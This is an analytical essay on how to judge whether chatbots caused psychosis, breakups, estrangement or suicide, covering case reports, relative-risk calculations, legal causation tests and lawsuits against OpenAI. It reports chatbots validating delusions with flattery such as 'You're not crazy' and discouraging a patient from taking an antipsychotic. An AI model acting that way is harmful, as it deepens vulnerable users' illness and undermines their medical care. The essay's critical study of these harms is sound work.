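*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London case with a more obvious alternative cause. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with a liquid preparation of psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked to GPT-4o at length and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

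ChatGPT's replies to him were at least as extravagant as anything Ms. A read. It told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". Both patients were also told "You're not crazy." Yet Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause, and say nobody can determine how much the chatbot contributed, if at all. Their transcript begins after the drug use. Someone who read only the replies would probably blame the chatbot more in this case than in Ms. A's, although the evidence that it started the illness is weaker.

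The chatbot's influence on his treatment is easier to judge. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and when he declined the drug in the emergency department, he cited advice from a chatbot. The advice is in the transcript and the refusal is in the hospital's account, so the evidence goes beyond the order of events. He might still have refused without the advice. After agreeing to olanzapine on the ward, he declined it again at a private clinic, where staff judged him able to make that decision. The chatbot may therefore have influenced when or why he refused more than whether he did.

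His recovery doesn't show what caused the psychosis either, because the hospital restricted his use of ChatGPT while he was also off drugs, sleeping properly and taking olanzapine. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", which is a reasonable list of possible causes.

He reported that when he put the same prompt to a different language model, the reply suggested that he speak to a doctor. If that result holds up, a chatbot could have answered him differently, but he might not have listened, since he was by then ignoring his family, friends and doctors.

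### Scoring a breakup

Suppose Felix fills in the Naranjo scale for his marriage. Nora left after she began using the chatbot (+2), her new lease confirms that she left (+1), and three years of quarrels about money could have ended the marriage on their own (−1). The total is 2, the same as for Ms. A. But if Nora had also started a new job or weekly lunches with her sister in January, either one would score 2 as well. The scale barely distinguishes between events that came before a breakup, because the questions that could do so have no usable answers.

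Stopping use of a chatbot doesn't show whether it caused a separation, because a separation doesn't fade once its cause is removed, as a rash can. If Nora deletes the app in July, she will still have a lease, and Felix will still remember what she said in April. She could therefore stay separated from him even if the chatbot had caused the breakup. If the couple reunited and then parted again after she went back to the app, the second separation would still be a poor test of the chatbot's effect, because Felix would know about the conversations by then and each of them would know that the other could leave.

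The timing of a breakup is also vague. Ms. A's doctors could place the start of her delusions within a night or two, whereas Nora may have taken a year to decide to leave. A doctor assessing a drug reaction can examine the person who took the drug, but Nora's breakup also depended on Felix, who never used the app.

Stopping and resuming chatbot use could be more informative for an outcome that rises and falls, such as weekly quarrels. If Nora had tossed a coin each Sunday in spring to decide whether to use the chatbot that week, and both partners had counted their quarrels, ten or twelve weeks might have revealed a large effect. The coin matters because otherwise she would use the chatbot most in the worst weeks. Even a large effect on quarrels would not show that the chatbot caused a breakup, since couples can quarrel often for decades without parting.

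Estrangement lies somewhere in between, since a son who has stopped answering his mother's calls can start again. If he resumes contact soon after he quits using the chatbot, that is some evidence that the chatbot caused the estrangement. But his mother will rarely know that he quit, and he may have quit because he had already decided to call her.

### What a dated log adds

Logs from groups of users show patterns, but one person's dated log can show who introduced a belief and whether it came before the chatbot endorsed it. Ms. A introduced hers when she asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She also told the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. Then it listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital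 resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her she was "at the edge of something".

This order rules out the simplest accusation, that the chatbot planted the idea. The chatbot may still have contributed, because wondering whether a dead brother left something behind is very different from being convinced that he did. Pierre and colleagues conclude that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. The log supports the claim that the replies encouraged her, and the shift from warning to encouragement is troubling. But "clearly" is too strong for the effect on her beliefs, because the log can't show what she would have believed by morning if the chatbot had kept to its first warning.

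In Nora's case, it would help to know when she first mentioned leaving, when the chatbot first endorsed it and when she first took a practical step. Suppose that on 12 January she writes that she sometimes imagines living alone, on 3 March the chatbot describes leaving as a healthy choice, and on 20 May she asks it how to rent a flat. She had the wish before the chatbot endorsed it, so Felix should drop the claim that the chatbot gave it to her. He could still argue that the chatbot turned a passing thought into a plan. The most important part of the log is then the eleven weeks between 3 March and 20 May. His argument is stronger if she mentions flats only after encouraging replies, and weaker if she mentions them just as often after replies that urge patience.

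The log should also be complete and read alongside other dated records, such as texts to her sister or searches for flats. Shah and Morrin had one complete discussion but acknowledge that the patient might have told ChatGPT how to behave in another chat that they couldn't see.

### From a relative risk to one person

A different approach starts with a group and works out how likely it is that exposure caused a typical member's case. Let I₁ be the incidence among heavy chatbot users and I₀ the incidence among everyone else, so that the relative risk, RR, is I₁/I₀. If heavy use caused all the extra cases, the share of heavy users' cases that it caused is

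probability of causation = (I₁ − I₀)/I₁ = (RR − 1)/RR.

In the invented study of schizophrenia, 200 of 1,000 non-users and 300 of 1,000 heavy users relapsed within a year, a relative risk of 1.5. About 200 of the heavy users would have relapsed anyway, and 100 relapsed because of the chatbot. The probability that the chatbot caused any one of the 300 relapses is therefore 0.5/1.5, or one in three. At a relative risk of 3 it is two in three, and at 10, roughly the figure for Doll and Hill's smokers, it is 90 per cent.

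In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The probability exceeds one half only if

(RR − 1)/RR > 1/2, so 2RR − 2 > RR, and therefore RR > 2.

Some American courts have therefore looked for a relative risk above 2, as Green and colleagues explain in their guide for judges. The rule gives crude results when courts apply it rigidly. At a relative risk of 1.5, all 300 heavy users who relapsed would lose in court, although the chatbot harmed 100 of them. At a relative risk of 3, 600 heavy users would have relapsed and all would win, although 200 of them would have relapsed without the chatbot.

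The formula is also reliable only if the relative risk reflects a causal effect. Heavy users could have six times the ordinary rate of first episodes merely because people who are falling ill spend more time talking to chatbots. The formula would then give 5/6, or 83 per cent, when the true figure was zero.

The formula can also understate causation, because it misses cases that exposure only brings forward. Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 would have a first psychotic episode by the age of 40, and that heavy chatbot use adds no cases but makes each one come two years earlier. A researcher who counts cases at 40 finds 100 in each group, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a zero probability that the chatbot caused any particular case. Yet all 100 heavy users who had an episode became ill two years earlier because of the chatbot. If heavy use also caused 50 new cases, the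 relative risk would be 1.5 and the formula would give a probability of one third, although the chatbot had affected all 150 people.

Details of the individual case can raise or lower the probability from the group's figure. Manjhi and colleagues describe drug-safety methods that combine a starting probability from population studies with evidence about the patient. In the earlier example, 300 heavy users relapsed, 100 of them because of the chatbot. If logs showed no symptoms before the first long conversation in 80 of those 100 cases and in 80 of the other 200, a patient with such a log would belong to a group of 160, half of whom relapsed because of the chatbot. The probability for that patient would rise from one third to one half.

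Nobody can do this calculation for a real chatbot case, because no study has produced a usable relative risk for delusions, breakups or estrangement. The hospital studies in Denmark and Tennessee had no proper comparison group, and the randomized trials measured milder outcomes. No one has measured how often suspicious-looking chat logs occur in people who would have fallen ill anyway. A lawyer who wants to blame a chatbot's sycophancy would need a more specific relative risk, one that compares a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one.

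### "But for" and "substantial factor"

Courts have their own tests of cause and don't always require a relative risk. Under the "but for" test, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is the counterfactual definition, with the added requirement that the comparison concern what the defendant did wrong. If the wrong was selling an excessively flattering chatbot, the court asks whether the harm would have happened with a less flattering one, rather than with no chatbot at all.

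California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, generally uses the "substantial factor" test. Its jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct ordinarily isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the two tests usually give the same result.

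The "but for" and "substantial factor" tests can give different results when two causes would each have been enough. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Neither fire passes the "but for" test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway, but a jury can find that both were substantial factors. If the chatbot and Nora's sister had each persuaded her to leave on the same evening, the "but for" test would give the absurd result that neither caused her to leave.

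American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for the harm it caused, even if a less vulnerable person would not have been harmed. But if a chatbot worsened an illness the user already had, the company would normally owe compensation only for the worsening. A lawyer for someone like Torous's patient with a well-managed illness would therefore have to separate the worsening from the existing illness.

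Courts also consider whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether someone's deliberate act broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether ChatGPT influenced the gunman.

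### Thirty-three suits and no verdict

On 3 February 2026, a California judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, including those of Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits in July, when plaintiffs' lawyers expected the total to reach 50 or more. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported 33 by 1 December. None appears to have reached a verdict. The number of suits doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm, because it depends on how many families find a lawyer.

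In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs make the general causation claim that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They blame features such as sycophancy, a memory for intimate details and constant availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". The judge granted the petition because the cases were complex and suitable for handling together, but did not endorse the claim about psychosis in the order.

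Each plaintiff will also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm in their particular case. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots (2026)*, a legal commentary, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts. It adds that courts may not accept a chatbot as a "product", because they have usually treated software as a service.

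The relatives of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, have sued twice. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). That would make the chatbot both an amplifier and a co-author, in the terms used by Flathers, Roux and Torous. In the second suit, in federal court, the relatives argue that the murder-suicide would not have happened without ChatGPT. They describe a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. This concedes that he was vulnerable, and OpenAI could use it to argue that he would have become dangerous anyway. The family's best reply is probably that even if he had become delusional without ChatGPT, his delusions might not have focused on his mother.

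OpenAI asked the federal court to put this suit aside, arguing that it was too similar to the one in state court. The judge refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling concerned only the overlap between the two suits, although headlines about such rulings can suggest that a court has found ChatGPT responsible.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He doesn't have to prove the hardest causal claim, that the chatbot made him ill, but he does have to show that its replies, and not the usual course of his illness, made him worse.

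In the suits over suicide, both sides rely on dates. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025, state in their *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. If so, he didn't first turn to it because he was suicidal, which counts against reverse causation, at least for his early use. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, an argument from confounding. Both statements could be true, and neither shows whether he would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

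In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias also died by suicide, said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers". The shared word suggests that the conversations and his despair were connected. The count doesn't show whether Mathias or ChatGPT used the word first, or whether he made the painting before or after those sessions. A dated log could show who used it first, and might help place the painting before or after the sessions.

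Courts can obtain logs that researchers can't. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's conversations to lawyers for his former girlfriend, who had sued the company. With logs, medical records and cross-examined witnesses, a trial could produce a more complete account than any study so far, though only of a single case.

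Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They may be able to win without proving what caused any one person's delusion, since a company can mislead customers about a risk whether or not a particular customer was harmed. A victory for the states would therefore not show whether the chatbot caused the harm alleged in the private suits.

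The private suits centre on deaths, self-harm and psychosis, which a family can document with a death certificate or a hospital admission. Divorce and estrangement are mostly background in these cases. Felix would struggle to find a lawyer, partly because his evidence is thin. Most American states also no longer let a spouse sue an outsider for breaking up a marriage, so he might not get into court even with good proof of cause.

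Megan Garcia brought the best-known suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, in October 2024, over the suicide of her teenage son. The defendants also included the company's founders and Google, which had invested in the product, according to the Daily Journal. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her suit and several others, which left the question of cause undecided. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make its internal emails public, and a family may accept because it can't face years of litigation.
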